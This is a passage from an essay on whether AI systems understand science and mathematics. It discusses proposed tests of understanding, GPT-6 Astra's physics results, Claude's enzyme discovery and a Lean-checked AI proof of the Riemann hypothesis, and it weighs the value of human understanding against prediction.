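In a footnote to the test, Krenn and colleagues allow that the student and the referee could in principle be machines. The chess researchers similarly used an earlier version of AlphaZero as a pupil to filter out most of the candidate concepts. Machine pupils could do the same in science and leave people with a much shorter list. But a pupil trained on the same hospital records as its teacher would probably learn the false lesson about asthma very easily.

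Krenn and Champion would like a measure of understanding that a computer can calculate and that does not depend on people. One reason is that the teaching test may measure human limits as well as machine understanding. In 2022, Krenn and his co-authors believed that a machine that truly understood something could always explain it to people, however far it was beyond present knowledge. He and Champion are less sure. People have little memory and compute slowly, so they look for simple models. A machine with different resources might develop models that no person could follow, and could then fail the test even if it understood them.

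### An exam with three kinds of question

Barman, Caron, Tom Claassen and de Regt propose to replace the referee's impression with an exam. They define understanding as an ability, not a mental state. They argue that people already judge one another this way, since no examiner looks inside a student's head. They reject the argument that language models cannot understand because they only guess the next word or do not work like brains. In their view, nobody has shown that understanding needs one particular mechanism.

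On their account, how well someone understands a phenomenon depends on how complete their information about it is, whether they can explain it, and how many correct conclusions they can draw about what would happen if things were different. Each has its own kind of question, which the table illustrates with a weight bobbing on a spring.

| Kind of question | What it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
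| What | Access to the relevant information | What is the stiffness of this spring? |
| Why | The ability to build an explanation | Why does a heavier weight bob more slowly? |
| What if | The ability to use the explanation | What would happen if the spring were four times as stiff? |

A weight hanging on a spring takes 2π√(*m*/*k*) to bob up and down once, where *m* is its mass and *k* the spring's stiffness, so a spring four times as stiff would halve the time. A machine can find this by putting numbers into the formula. Barman and colleagues therefore distinguish changes to something inside the model, such as the stiffness, from changes that come from outside it, such as the spring breaking. Moving the apparatus to the Moon is another outside change. A pendulum would take about two and a half times as long to swing there, but an ideal spring would keep the same time as on Earth, because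 weaker gravity only changes how far the weight hangs down. Someone who has only learned that pendulums slow down on the Moon might well expect the spring to slow down too.

A why-question can be about a single fact, a contrast or a resemblance. An examiner might ask why one patient recovered and another did not, or why hedgehogs and bears both hibernate. Questions about unusual contrasts are especially useful because a machine is unlikely to find existing answers to them.

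The score depends on the number of correct answers, and some questions count for more than others. Barman and colleagues don't specify the weights, and changing them can change which program scores higher. Suppose an exam has ten questions of each kind. One program answers ten what-questions, seven why-questions and two what-if questions correctly, and a rival answers six, five and six. If every question is worth one point, the first program wins 19 to 17. If a why-question is worth two points and a what-if question three, the rival wins 34 to 30. Choosing the weights therefore means taking a position on what understanding mainly consists of.

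Barman and colleagues include all three kinds of question, even though anyone who can answer the what-if questions can presumably answer the others. On a test with only what-if questions, a program that can explain a phenomenon but cannot reason about changes to it would get the same score as one that knows nothing. The researchers also want specialists in each field to write the questions, keep the answers off the internet, vary the format and repeat the exam.

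Marking is harder when a question has no single correct answer. *The Debate Over Understanding* and similar philosophical work offer little help with this, but *The Illusion of What If* (2026) offers one solution by giving each of its 220 what-if questions its own marking guide. About half of the questions are on science and technology. The guides list plausible mechanisms and constraints without prescribing one conclusion, and the score combines the soundness of the causal steps with the quality of the explanation.

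Barman and colleagues also revise the teaching test. The student takes one exam before the lesson and another afterwards, with different questions on the same material. The teacher takes a separate exam, so a slow student no longer makes the teacher look ignorant. Examiners mark all the exams against correct answers, so a teacher and a student who share a mistake both lose points. Like the chess study, this design would need a comparison group, because students may improve through practice alone.

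A test of new understanding has no answer key, so Barman and colleagues suggest asking machines what-if questions that nobody can answer yet, keeping the replies, and marking them once research has settled the questions. The whole benchmark was a proposal in 2024. According to the notes to a November 2025 episode of the podcast Brain Inspired, de Regt and his colleagues had begun to work on whether people and machines could share a benchmark.

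### Forty-nine calculations out of fifty

In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. The model got the right final answer on 49 of them, at an average cost of less than three dollars each. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of errors in the human solutions.

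The model could not have looked these answers up, and a program that only imitated human solutions would not have corrected them. This is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can apply physical theories to new cases. People would accept the same score from a physicist as sufficient evidence of understanding the physics.

That credit rests on experience with people, who can usually explain a calculation if they can do it. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2022) warns that tests suited to people may not suit machines. BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of reasoning about arguments by using accidental correlations in the test that people do not normally notice. Such correlations are unlikely to explain GPT-6 Astra's results, but a machine might still have only some of the abilities that go together in a physicist.

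The score is incomplete evidence that the model meets Krenn and colleagues' first condition. A correct final answer shows that the model can calculate, but not whether it could have foreseen roughly how the answer would turn out. In Barman and colleagues' scheme, calculating a new case resembles answering a what-if question about a change inside the model, but a score based on final answers gives no credit for explaining why. The problems were also well defined, so someone had already decided what to calculate. De Regt thinks that deciding what to leave out of a model is a large part of what understanding a theory enables scientists to do.

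Critics have long complained that quantum mechanics is an effective way to calculate but does not provide conceptual understanding. If they are right, physicists have been getting correct answers for a century from a theory they do not fully understand, and a machine could too. But anyone who says that GPT-6 Astra does not understand quantum mechanics because it only calculates would then have to say the same about many physicists.

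A more informative test could use the same 50 problems. Before calculating, the model would predict whether the result should grow or shrink when one quantity doubles. Afterwards, it would identify the assumption the result depends on most and explain what would change without it. Physicists could check the replies by doing the full calculations. A model that calculates this well would probably answer many of these questions correctly, but the published score does not show that.

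### A limited kind of understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, sets a lower standard on purpose. The paper, from April, defines a "systematic understanding" that could belong to people, animals, organisations or machines. A system understands some property of a target if it meets four requirements:

1. It contains a model that is adequate for some aspect of the target.
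2. The model tracks the property without memorising it.
3. Stable links connect the model to the target, such as the fixed rules that turn a chessboard into input and the output into a move.
4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

Freeborn explains memorising in terms of the length of a description. If *D* is the data and *H* a hypothesis about them, the hypothesis has captured a pattern only if

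*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

where *L* is the length of the shortest suitable code and *L*(*D* | *H*) is what remains to be written down once the hypothesis is known. Suppose a table lists the pressure of a gas at 1,000 temperatures and each pressure takes 10 bits, or 10,000 bits in all. The rule that pressure is proportional to temperature might take 200 bits, with another 2 bits per entry to correct small errors. That makes 2,200 bits, so the rule has captured something. A program that stores the whole table saves nothing.

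A shorter description of the data is not sufficient for understanding. If the wolves in a set of pictures stand in front of snow, the snow also makes the pictures' labels easier to summarise. Freeborn therefore requires the predictions to hold under changes that should not matter, such as photographing the wolf on grass. This requirement could help produce the computable measure that Krenn and Champion want, though someone still has to decide which changes should not matter.

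By this standard, some networks understand. One network learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a picture of the board. Researchers trained a second, smaller network to read the position from the first one's activations, and it got only about 2 per cent of the squares wrong. They then altered the activations so that the second network read a different position from them. The first network's predictions shifted towards moves that would be legal in the new position, even when that position could not occur in a real game.

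Vafa and colleagues got a less favorable result for Othello. When they fine-tuned their network to reproduce the board position, it often made mistakes. The findings are compatible on Freeborn's account, because a system can understand one property of a target without understanding another.

Another network learned clock arithmetic (on a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). At first it memorised its training sums and failed on others. Much later in training, it learned a general rule that worked on those too. It learned the rule only because the researchers penalised large connection strengths, which favours simple solutions.

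Such tidy results are exceptional, according to Freeborn's "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis". Networks usually learn a patchwork of rules that each work in some region, expressed in variables that do not match the natural ones. Training easily produces these patchworks, and once the error is low, nothing forces the network to replace them with a few general principles. Freeborn admits that much human understanding is also piecemeal, as when a physicist catches a ball without solving Newton's equations.

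The account explains well how one network can do impressively on some questions and fail badly on others that look easier. For anyone interested in explanation, its weakness is that it requires so little. By its definition, the pneumonia network would seem to understand the death rate under the hospital's existing treatment, although nothing in the network explained why the rate was low. Freeborn acknowledges that the definition leaves out causal mechanisms and that meeting it does not amount to scientific understanding in the fullest sense. Freeborn also leaves language models for later work, since one would first have to ask whether they understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. The paper therefore does not settle whether GPT-6 Astra understands.

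### Missing skills and missing communities

Stuart also treats understanding as a skill, but denies that current algorithms have the skills it requires. This claim could stop being true as machines improve. The physics calculations are evidence against it but don't refute it, because the required skills may include choosing a worthwhile question and judging when an answer is good enough, and people did both in *TheoPhysEval*.

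Collins argues that discovery needs a community that invents language, an objection that a machine could not meet by scoring higher on tests. When physicists worked out the idea of entropy in the nineteenth century, for instance, they needed a new word, and they had to agree on its meaning and teach others to use it. A program trained on existing text starts with the words people already have.

*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* makes the related point that no individual holds scientific understanding. If so, a lone physicist cannot make a discovery in Collins's sense either. Scientists make discoveries by taking part in a community, and a machine might take part too, by proposing terms that people adopt, correct or ignore. Groups of AI agents could also coin terms among themselves, although new labels alone would not make a language. Collins's argument therefore seems stronger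 against a machine that works alone than against one that works among scientists.

| Position | What understanding or discovery requires | Verdict on machines |
|---|---|---|
| Krenn and colleagues | Using a theory in new contexts without exact computation, or teaching it to an expert | Possible, but no examples by 2022 |
| Barman and colleagues | Good answers to what, why and what-if questions | Possible by degrees, and open to testing |
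| Freeborn | An internal model that tracks a real pattern and supports prediction | Many networks have it, usually in fragments |
| Stuart | The right skills | Current algorithms lack them |
| Collins | A community that invents language | A machine on its own cannot make discoveries |

Most of these positions are compatible with the same facts about a given machine. Freeborn and Stuart, for example, could agree on everything a network can do and still disagree about whether to call it understanding, because they have different criteria for understanding. Collins disagrees with the others about what to test, because an exam for a single machine would not measure what he cares about.

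### An enzyme system with no known function

A biological discovery from September 2026 raises the same questions outside exams. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits the company's AI model with a discovery about reverse transcriptases, made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". These enzymes copy RNA into DNA, and biologists use them in many laboratory techniques.

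Biologists usually search DNA databases with programs that find relatives of known genes and sort them by features chosen in advance. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, a technical report from Anthropic by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, points out that such programs miss anything unusual that those features don't capture. Experts can spot such oddities by looking at the sequences, but the databases hold billions of sequences. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know whether language models could do some of this work.

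*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 950 AI agents to search for enzyme systems. The search took 21 hours and covered 1.9 billion groups of related proteins. *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20 for further study.

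One of the best candidates was a family of enzymes that Yoon and colleagues call array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART). It occurs in jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The enzyme's gene comes with a partner gene and an array of DNA units, each about 200 letters long. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system behind modern gene editing, which also contains repeated DNA. When such a virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the array is highly active and appears as separate units. Yoon and colleagues think this may mean that different RNAs direct the enzyme.

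Nobody knew what the system does, and finding a pattern does not establish its function. Anthropic acknowledges this, and its page still described the function as unknown after an update on 28 October. The company notes that CRISPR also began as an unusual repeat that someone noticed. The comparison is fair, but it also shows how much work may remain. Researchers described the CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they help bacteria resist viruses until 2007.

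Credit for the pattern is also in dispute. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mestre, a researcher at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished doctoral work described it first. The Irish Times adds that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. If Mestre merely found the pattern earlier, Claude could still have found it independently, and two independent finds would make it more likely that the pattern is real. But if Claude had somehow learned of his work, its find would be closer to a rediscovery.

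Anthropic's best evidence for independence is its record of the agents' sessions. Yoon and colleagues say the transcripts show Claude examining the DNA directly and recognising that the repeats were unusual. They also traced this behaviour to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it credible that Claude noticed the repeats in the sequences, but it does not rule out that something in its training had made it more likely to single them out.

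Claude worked as an instrument for much of the search. It went through 1.9 billion groups of proteins and sorted candidates, which earlier programs also did, though less flexibly. Anthropic's scientists did part of a discoverer's work by choosing reverse transcriptases as the subject. Noticing the repeats is harder to classify. Software has been able to find repeated DNA since the 1990s, but someone had to decide to run it and then judge whether the result was odd. According to Anthropic's evidence, Claude noticed the repeats itself, which is a real step from instrument towards discoverer because people usually did the noticing in Krenn and colleagues' survey.

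In Barman and colleagues' terms, the find answers a what-question, which is not yet a step to understanding. The suggestion about RNA begins to answer a why-question. The unknown function is still a good test, because no textbook contains the answer. Before the next experiment, Claude and a group of biologists could each write down what they expect to happen to the virus, and why, if someone deletes the partner gene or replaces the different units in the array with copies of a single one.

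## AI-written proofs and the case for human understanding

A proof can settle a question for good even if no one understands it, unlike an unexplained enzyme system, which is only a beginning until someone finds out what it does. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code. Programs have checked all of it, but no person has read it through. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who said a few days after the release, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

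### What the hypothesis says

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called li(*x*) predicts how many there are up to any number *x*. Up to a million, it gives about 78,628. The true count is 78,498, so the formula is off by 130. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error always stays small. For every *x* from 2,657 upwards,

|number of primes up to *x* − li(*x*)| < √*x* · ln(*x*) / 8π

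For a million, the right-hand side is about 550.

Bernhard Riemann stated the hypothesis in 1859. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every complex number at which the zeta function equals zero has a real part of exactly ½. Each of these zeros contributes a wave to the count of primes, and its real part determines how fast the wave grows.

Hardly any mathematicians doubted this before November. Computers had checked more than 12 trillion zeros and found no exception. But such evidence can mislead. In every case computed so far, li(*x*) is larger than the true count, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that the order reverses infinitely often. Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had also proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those now hold without the "if",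 whether or not anyone can explain the proof.

### What the Lean checks certify

Alpöge's code is in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A formal proof in Lean spells out every inference, starting from the axioms. A program called the kernel, which is short enough for people to read, checks that each inference follows the rules. This check doesn't depend on how the author came up with the proof, so a valid proof would pass even if Claude had guessed every line.

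The main danger is that the code proves something other than what people think. On 12 November, Buzzard posted four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by AI. Torres (2026) summarises them in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The communities that develop Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, answered all four in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), posted the day after Alpöge's announcement.

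1. **Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean?** A program could "prove" the hypothesis by defining zeta as some function with no zeros. But Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which experts in number theory had vetted.
2. **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it without errors and got the same exported proof.
3. **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with the one in Mathlib and found that they matched exactly.
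4. **Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug?** Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. For two of these checkers there is even a formal proof, which takes set theory for granted, that no false proof can get past them.

Individual mathematicians also checked the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published his logs in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compile and that an independent kernel accepted the 1,484,729 declarations behind the main theorems. Both found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. This matters because a proof could otherwise assume a hard step as an extra axiom instead of proving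 it.

Anyone who accepts the theorem on this basis still has to trust that set theory is consistent and that several different programs don't share an error. Mathematicians usually take much more on trust when they rely on a long proof outside their field.

However, the checks show only that the code is correct. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying an OpenAI result on fluid flow did not correspond to the written proof. Alpöge released no written proof, so there could be no such mismatch, but the accounts that other people are now writing could still be wrong even though the code is correct.

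### What people can and cannot read in it

*AI is turning math into a science* (Cutts, 2026) estimates that reading all 17 million lines at an ordinary pace, without stopping to think about any of them, would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days, or over 13 working years. Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted he had exaggerated as a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the true figure as about 60,000 pages.

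Alpöge described the main idea in a short note, but the note did not help much. One expert told Quanta Magazine for *Transformation*, its running series on AI and mathematics, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

Within a day, though, readers had worked out the argument's overall structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by Bartosz Naskręcki, divides the proof into one very hard estimate and two steps that specialists understand well.

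Under the estimate, certain combinations of weighted prime counts, taken over certain long stretches of numbers, never exceed their expected value by more than *x*^(½ + 9ε), where ε can be as small as one likes. Suppose that zeta had a zero with real part 0.6. Roughly speaking, the wave from that zero would grow like *x*^0.6. With ε = 0.01, the limit is *x*^0.59, so the crests of the wave would eventually exceed it. The same reasoning rules out every zero with a real part above ½. A zero with real part 0.4 is also impossible, because a symmetry of zeta would require it to have a partner with real part 0.6.

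People can therefore explain why the estimate implies the hypothesis, but they could not yet explain why the estimate is true. Its proof relies on chains of "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another. Each chain has about √*x* lifts, or about a thousand when *x* is a million. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

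By the end of November, several people had tried to make the proof easier to read, and most of them had AI do much of the drafting.

| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's Lean proof | About 17 million lines | Nothing |
| Shortened Lean proof by Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, readable edition | About 300,000 lines | Nothing |
| Rubinstein's guide | 265 pages | Thirteen hypotheses behind the main inequality |
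| Jimmie Adriazola's account | 73 pages | Some steps, which it lists |

Someone reading at Cutts's pace could get through the shortened proof in about 63 working days, if its lines are about as long as the original's. That is remarkable progress in the five days since Sernau's version appeared on 25 November. But the complete versions were still code, and the versions in ordinary mathematical prose had gaps, mostly in the difficult parts. Mathematicians are clearly interested in the proof. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of them crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear about it. According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling the ideas to take years.

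### AI proofs that experts have understood

Other AI proofs from the same autumn were much easier to learn from. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the weaker claim that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that experts have unpacked this proof. They had expected a proof to need new concepts, but this one relies on hidden connections between old ones. Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it uses, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". On the unification account of understanding, an explanation should tie together ideas that people already have, as this proof does. The familiar ideas also give specialists somewhere to start reading.

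The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, from quantum computing, is an even clearer contrast. If a quantum computer reads *T* bits of its input before it answers yes or no, its probability of answering yes is a polynomial in the input bits, of degree at most 2*T*. The conjecture is that if this probability varies much from one input to another, some single bit has a sizeable influence on it. An ordinary computer can work out which bit that is, read it, and repeat with the simpler polynomial that remains. After a moderate number of reads, the answer is nearly settled for most inputs. So if the conjecture is true, a quantum computer doesn't need exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one for most inputs.

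Aaronson and Andris Ambainis worked out that consequence in 2009 but could not prove that the influential bit always exists. In early November 2026, a research system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence, using an unreleased Anthropic model, found a proof on the third day of a run. The Quantum Insider reported this that month in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*. The proof has a Lean certificate, like Alpöge's, but Aaronson writes in his November post *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that human experts have also gone through and understood it.

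OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, released on 6 October, lies somewhere in between. The theorem applies, for example, to the problem of splitting a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least about 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The theorem implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, which means that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to thousands of problems for which none is known. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

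To recognise the construction as new, Moshkovitz had to follow it well enough to compare it with earlier attempts. In that respect, people have already learned more from this proof than from Alpöge's main estimate. But recognising that an idea is new takes less than understanding why it works, and her remark does not show how well anyone understands why this one works. The remark suggests that machines now produce the kind of unfamiliar idea that Krenn and colleagues could not find inside trained networks in 2022. This idea was written out as a proof, so nobody had to extract it from a network's activations.

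These examples suggest that AI authorship alone does not explain the trouble with the Riemann proof. Length and subject matter seem to matter more, though style may also contribute. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) finds that AI tends to rebuild results from the foundations where a human author would cite a known theorem. Readers who expect this can prepare for it. This tendency may also partly explain why Sernau's team could shorten the Riemann proof so much, though nobody has shown that.

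### Must a proof be intelligible?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue that mathematicians are right to be unhappy with proofs like Alpöge's. A proof gives someone a reason to believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it, because a mathematician can in principle check it alone. For most of history, they say, finding a proof also required grasping the ideas that make the theorem true, which other mathematicians could then discuss and extend. Proofs could justify belief because people could understand and share them, and people can't do either with a proof that no human can grasp.

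Some mathematicians had reached a similar view before there was a real case to apply it to. According to Cutts, Jordan Ellenberg said a year before Alpöge's announcement, of an imagined giant Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, "I just don't care that that exists".

The natural reply is that certainty and insight are separate goods, and that mathematicians usually got both because only people wrote proofs. Even a two-line proof can give certainty without insight. For example, the first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², as in 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. One proof says that if this is true for *n*, then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which is (*n* + 1)². Since the claim holds for *n* = 1, it holds for every number after that. This is completely convincing, but many people read it without seeing why the sums are squares.

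Another proof uses tiles. Placing three tiles around the corner of a single tile makes a two-by-two square, and placing five around that makes a three-by-three square. Each odd number is the number of tiles in the L-shaped border that turns one square into the next. Someone who has seen this can try the same thing with cubes, adding a shell of blocks each time, and find that 1 + 7 + 19 = 27. Both proofs establish the theorem equally well, but the tile proof is easier to adapt to new problems.

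A proof that people can understand isn't necessarily correct either. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, a colleague posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. People could read it, but it was wrong. McBurnett describes how about ninety people and their AI agents translated it into Lean and found 293 statements that were false as printed. The whole proof rested on one step that is equivalent to the hypothesis itself. Being able to read the proof helped people find the mistake, but it didn't make the theorem any more certain.

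De Toffoli and Duede's point about not relying on anyone's word is probably also weaker than it looks. Rubinstein published his scripts, so anyone with enough computing power can repeat his checks, and a sceptic who distrusts the existing kernels can write another. By contrast, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, fills more than ten thousand pages by about a hundred mathematicians, and nearly everyone who uses the theorem takes it on trust. The Lean proof does better if the test is whether one person could check a proof without taking anyone's word for it.

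They could answer that someone who reruns the check learns that every step is valid without seeing any of them. This is the part of their argument that holds. Duede argued earlier that a neural network's opacity does not matter when people justify its suggestion independently, as they did with the theorem about knots. In Alpöge's proof, the justification itself is opaque. Lean makes it reliable but gives mathematicians no ideas to work with.

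*Epistemic Value of Proof* criticises the common view that an informal proof is only shorthand for a formal one. Philosophers who share this doubt say that informal proofs contain knowledge of the subject that a string of symbols lacks, or that the two kinds of proof need different things to succeed. If they are right, a good explanation contains something that the Lean code leaves out, so the code is not the ideal form of the proof and the explanation is more than a convenience for readers. That would be a reason to want both, since the code still establishes the theorem.

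*The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), an essay about an earlier AI proof in fluid dynamics, argues that mathematicians should wait to accept the result until someone can explain it. It also reports the opposing view of Tim Gowers and Scott Armstrong, who think understanding will still come, but now after the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, waiting would mean treating hundreds of dependent theorems as unproved when nobody seriously doubts them. It seems better to accept the theorem and say that the explanation is still missing. De Toffoli and Duede are right about what mathematicians lack, but they could say so and still call Alpöge's code a proof.

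### Rewarding people who digest proofs

Terence Tao argues that if mathematicians can be certain a theorem is true without understanding why, their profession is wrong to give nearly all its credit to whoever proves it first. He made this argument in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, his public lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, some months before the Riemann proof. He expects a shift from "proof scarcity to an era of proof abundance". As McBurnett reports, he wants less emphasis on being first and more on what he calls digestion, which covers exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalisation. Tao considers canonicalisation, in which a result is "given its right proof rather than its first proof", the most valuable part of the process.

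When the Riemann proof appeared, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) listed three AI-assisted results from the same day in order of how well people had digested them. A human-readable proof about the equations for ideal fluids came first, and Alpöge's proof came last.

The history of mathematics supports Tao's proposal. Mathematicians now teach many famous theorems through proofs that look nothing like the originals, and the later proofs are usually what made the ideas useful. His proposal would also make disputes over who found something first, such as the one over Claude's enzyme system, less important.

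Rewarding digestion is harder than rewarding proof, though, because nobody has a kernel that can check explanations. Grant Sanderson, who makes popular films about mathematics, suggests in *If math is more than proof* (2026) that a novel and compelling "motivated explanation" should earn academic credit comparable to that for solving an open problem. Judges would still have to decide what is compelling, and readers can be wrong about how much they have understood. Asking readers what would happen if the argument were applied to a different function would be a better test than asking whether they liked the explanation. In 1936, Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn found a function that has much the same symmetry as zeta but also has zeros off the critical line. A good explanation of the Riemann proof should let a reader say where the argument fails for that function. Part of the answer is that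 the opening estimate doesn't apply, because the function is not built from the primes in the way that zeta is. Someone who could answer the same question about each step in the chain of theta lifts would understand the proof far better than anyone did in November.

Machines may also take over digestion. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* quotes M. Levent Doğan, who asks why anyone should assume that AI will prove theorems extremely well "while remaining fundamentally incapable of explaining them". The early evidence is mixed. AI drafted both Rubinstein's guide and Adriazola's account under their direction, but Tao says that AI exposition still tends to dwell on trivial points and rush through the interesting ones. AI exposition may improve quickly, so mathematicians would be unwise to base their case for human work on its current flaws.

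Even if Claude wrote a perfect explanation of a proof, nobody would understand the proof until they had read the explanation and thought it through. According to Quanta Magazine, Hexagon, a new preprint server for mathematics, asks contributors how much of a paper AI wrote and how much of it they understand themselves. The question about understanding would still be worth asking if AI wrote every paper in full.

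### The case that prediction and control are enough

With Lean, mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct without understanding why the result is true. Scientists have no equivalent way to check claims about nature. An experiment can confirm a prediction under the conditions tested, but people usually rely on some idea of why it came true to decide where else it will hold. Science may therefore need understanding more than mathematics does, though not everyone agrees.

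The statistician Leo Breiman argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that his colleagues were too attached to simple models. They assumed that a tidy equation had produced the data, estimated its numbers and drew conclusions about nature, often without checking how well the equation predicted. Breiman preferred to treat nature as a black box and judge models by their accuracy on new cases. In one of his examples, which used records of 155 hepatitis patients, a standard equation had an error rate of 17.4 per cent. A random forest, which takes the majority prediction of many simple decision rules, reduced it to 12.3 per cent and identified a partly different set of measurements as important. Breiman argued that if a readable model predicts worse than an opaque one, its account of nature is also less trustworthy.

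Chris Anderson, then the editor of *Wired*, went much further in his 2008 essay *The End of Theory*. With enough data, he wrote, "correlation is enough". A Google service launched the same year became an early test of the idea. It estimated levels of flu from people's searches and worked well at first, but in early 2013 its estimates of doctor visits for flu-like illness were about double the official figure. Nobody could tell from the correlations alone which ones would last.

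People who defend prediction now have much better examples. Europe's main weather centre has run a neural network alongside its physics-based forecasts since 2025, and biologists worldwide rely on AlphaFold's structures. Schwartz's question of whether people need to understand an AI's conclusions at all is therefore harder to dismiss than it was in 2022. There is also an older example from medicine. Patients have benefited from general anaesthetics since the 1840s, although doctors still have no complete explanation of how they work.

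The defenders can also repair Anderson's argument by training models on experiments as well as records. Suppose the invented hospital, where asthma seemed to protect people with pneumonia, assigned care at random and gave a network the results. The network would predict that 24 per cent of patients with asthma die under ordinary care and 4 per cent under intensive care. It would send them to intensive care without representing anything about lungs. A system that can reliably predict the effect of each possible action, and can search through the actions, seems to offer everything a patient wants from medical science.

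This is a strong position, and examples of bad predictors do not refute it. But the trial in the example was possible only because someone suspected that care mattered. A program could propose the treatments to test, much as one proposed designs for gravitational wave detectors, and it might do so better than people. Because it cannot test everything, it needs some way to judge which untested actions are promising. If it judges them using a general grasp of causes, then its predictions do depend on understanding, and that understanding is in the machine.

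### Science for human minds

The philosopher Angela Potochnik thinks that science aims at human understanding. In *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017), she starts from scientists' widespread and deliberate use of false assumptions, such as treating gas molecules as points and populations as infinite. Scientists often keep these assumptions even when their computers could manage without them, which would be a mistake if they were aiming for a complete and true account of the world. Potochnik argues that the world is far too complicated for anyone to take in, so scientists pick out particular causal patterns, depending on what they want to understand, and ignore the rest. In her view, an idealisation is useful because it makes a pattern easier for human minds to see.

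*Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, an October 2026 framework, argues that people would still have a reason to do science in that situation, because the understanding that science aims at is for human minds. On this view, a machine that predicted everything would not have finished science. Communities hold this understanding collectively, so the goal is for them to keep understanding the world together. Each person doesn't need to follow everything, which was already impossible long before AI.

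The history of the Riemann hypothesis fits this account rather well. Mathematicians already believed the hypothesis, and within a day they were certain of it. If they had wanted only the truth, they would have stopped there, but dozens of them immediately began to analyze the proof.

An obvious objection is that governments pay for laboratories to get vaccines and better crops, not so that scientists can enjoy understanding things. Potochnik describes what scientists have been doing, which doesn't show that the public should prefer a theory of cancer people can understand to a cure they can't. I doubt that many people would, and Potochnik's view doesn't require them to, because science can have practical aims as well. The harder question is what happens when there isn't enough money for both aims. A society could decide to get its cures from machines and support human understanding as something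 like a public art, in which case science would be smaller than it is now but would still have a purpose.

### Contesting and correcting results

Duede and the sociologist James Evans warn that AI may let people control nature without understanding it, and that people in that position cannot contest or correct what the machines produce. This should give even someone who cares only about cures a reason to value human understanding.

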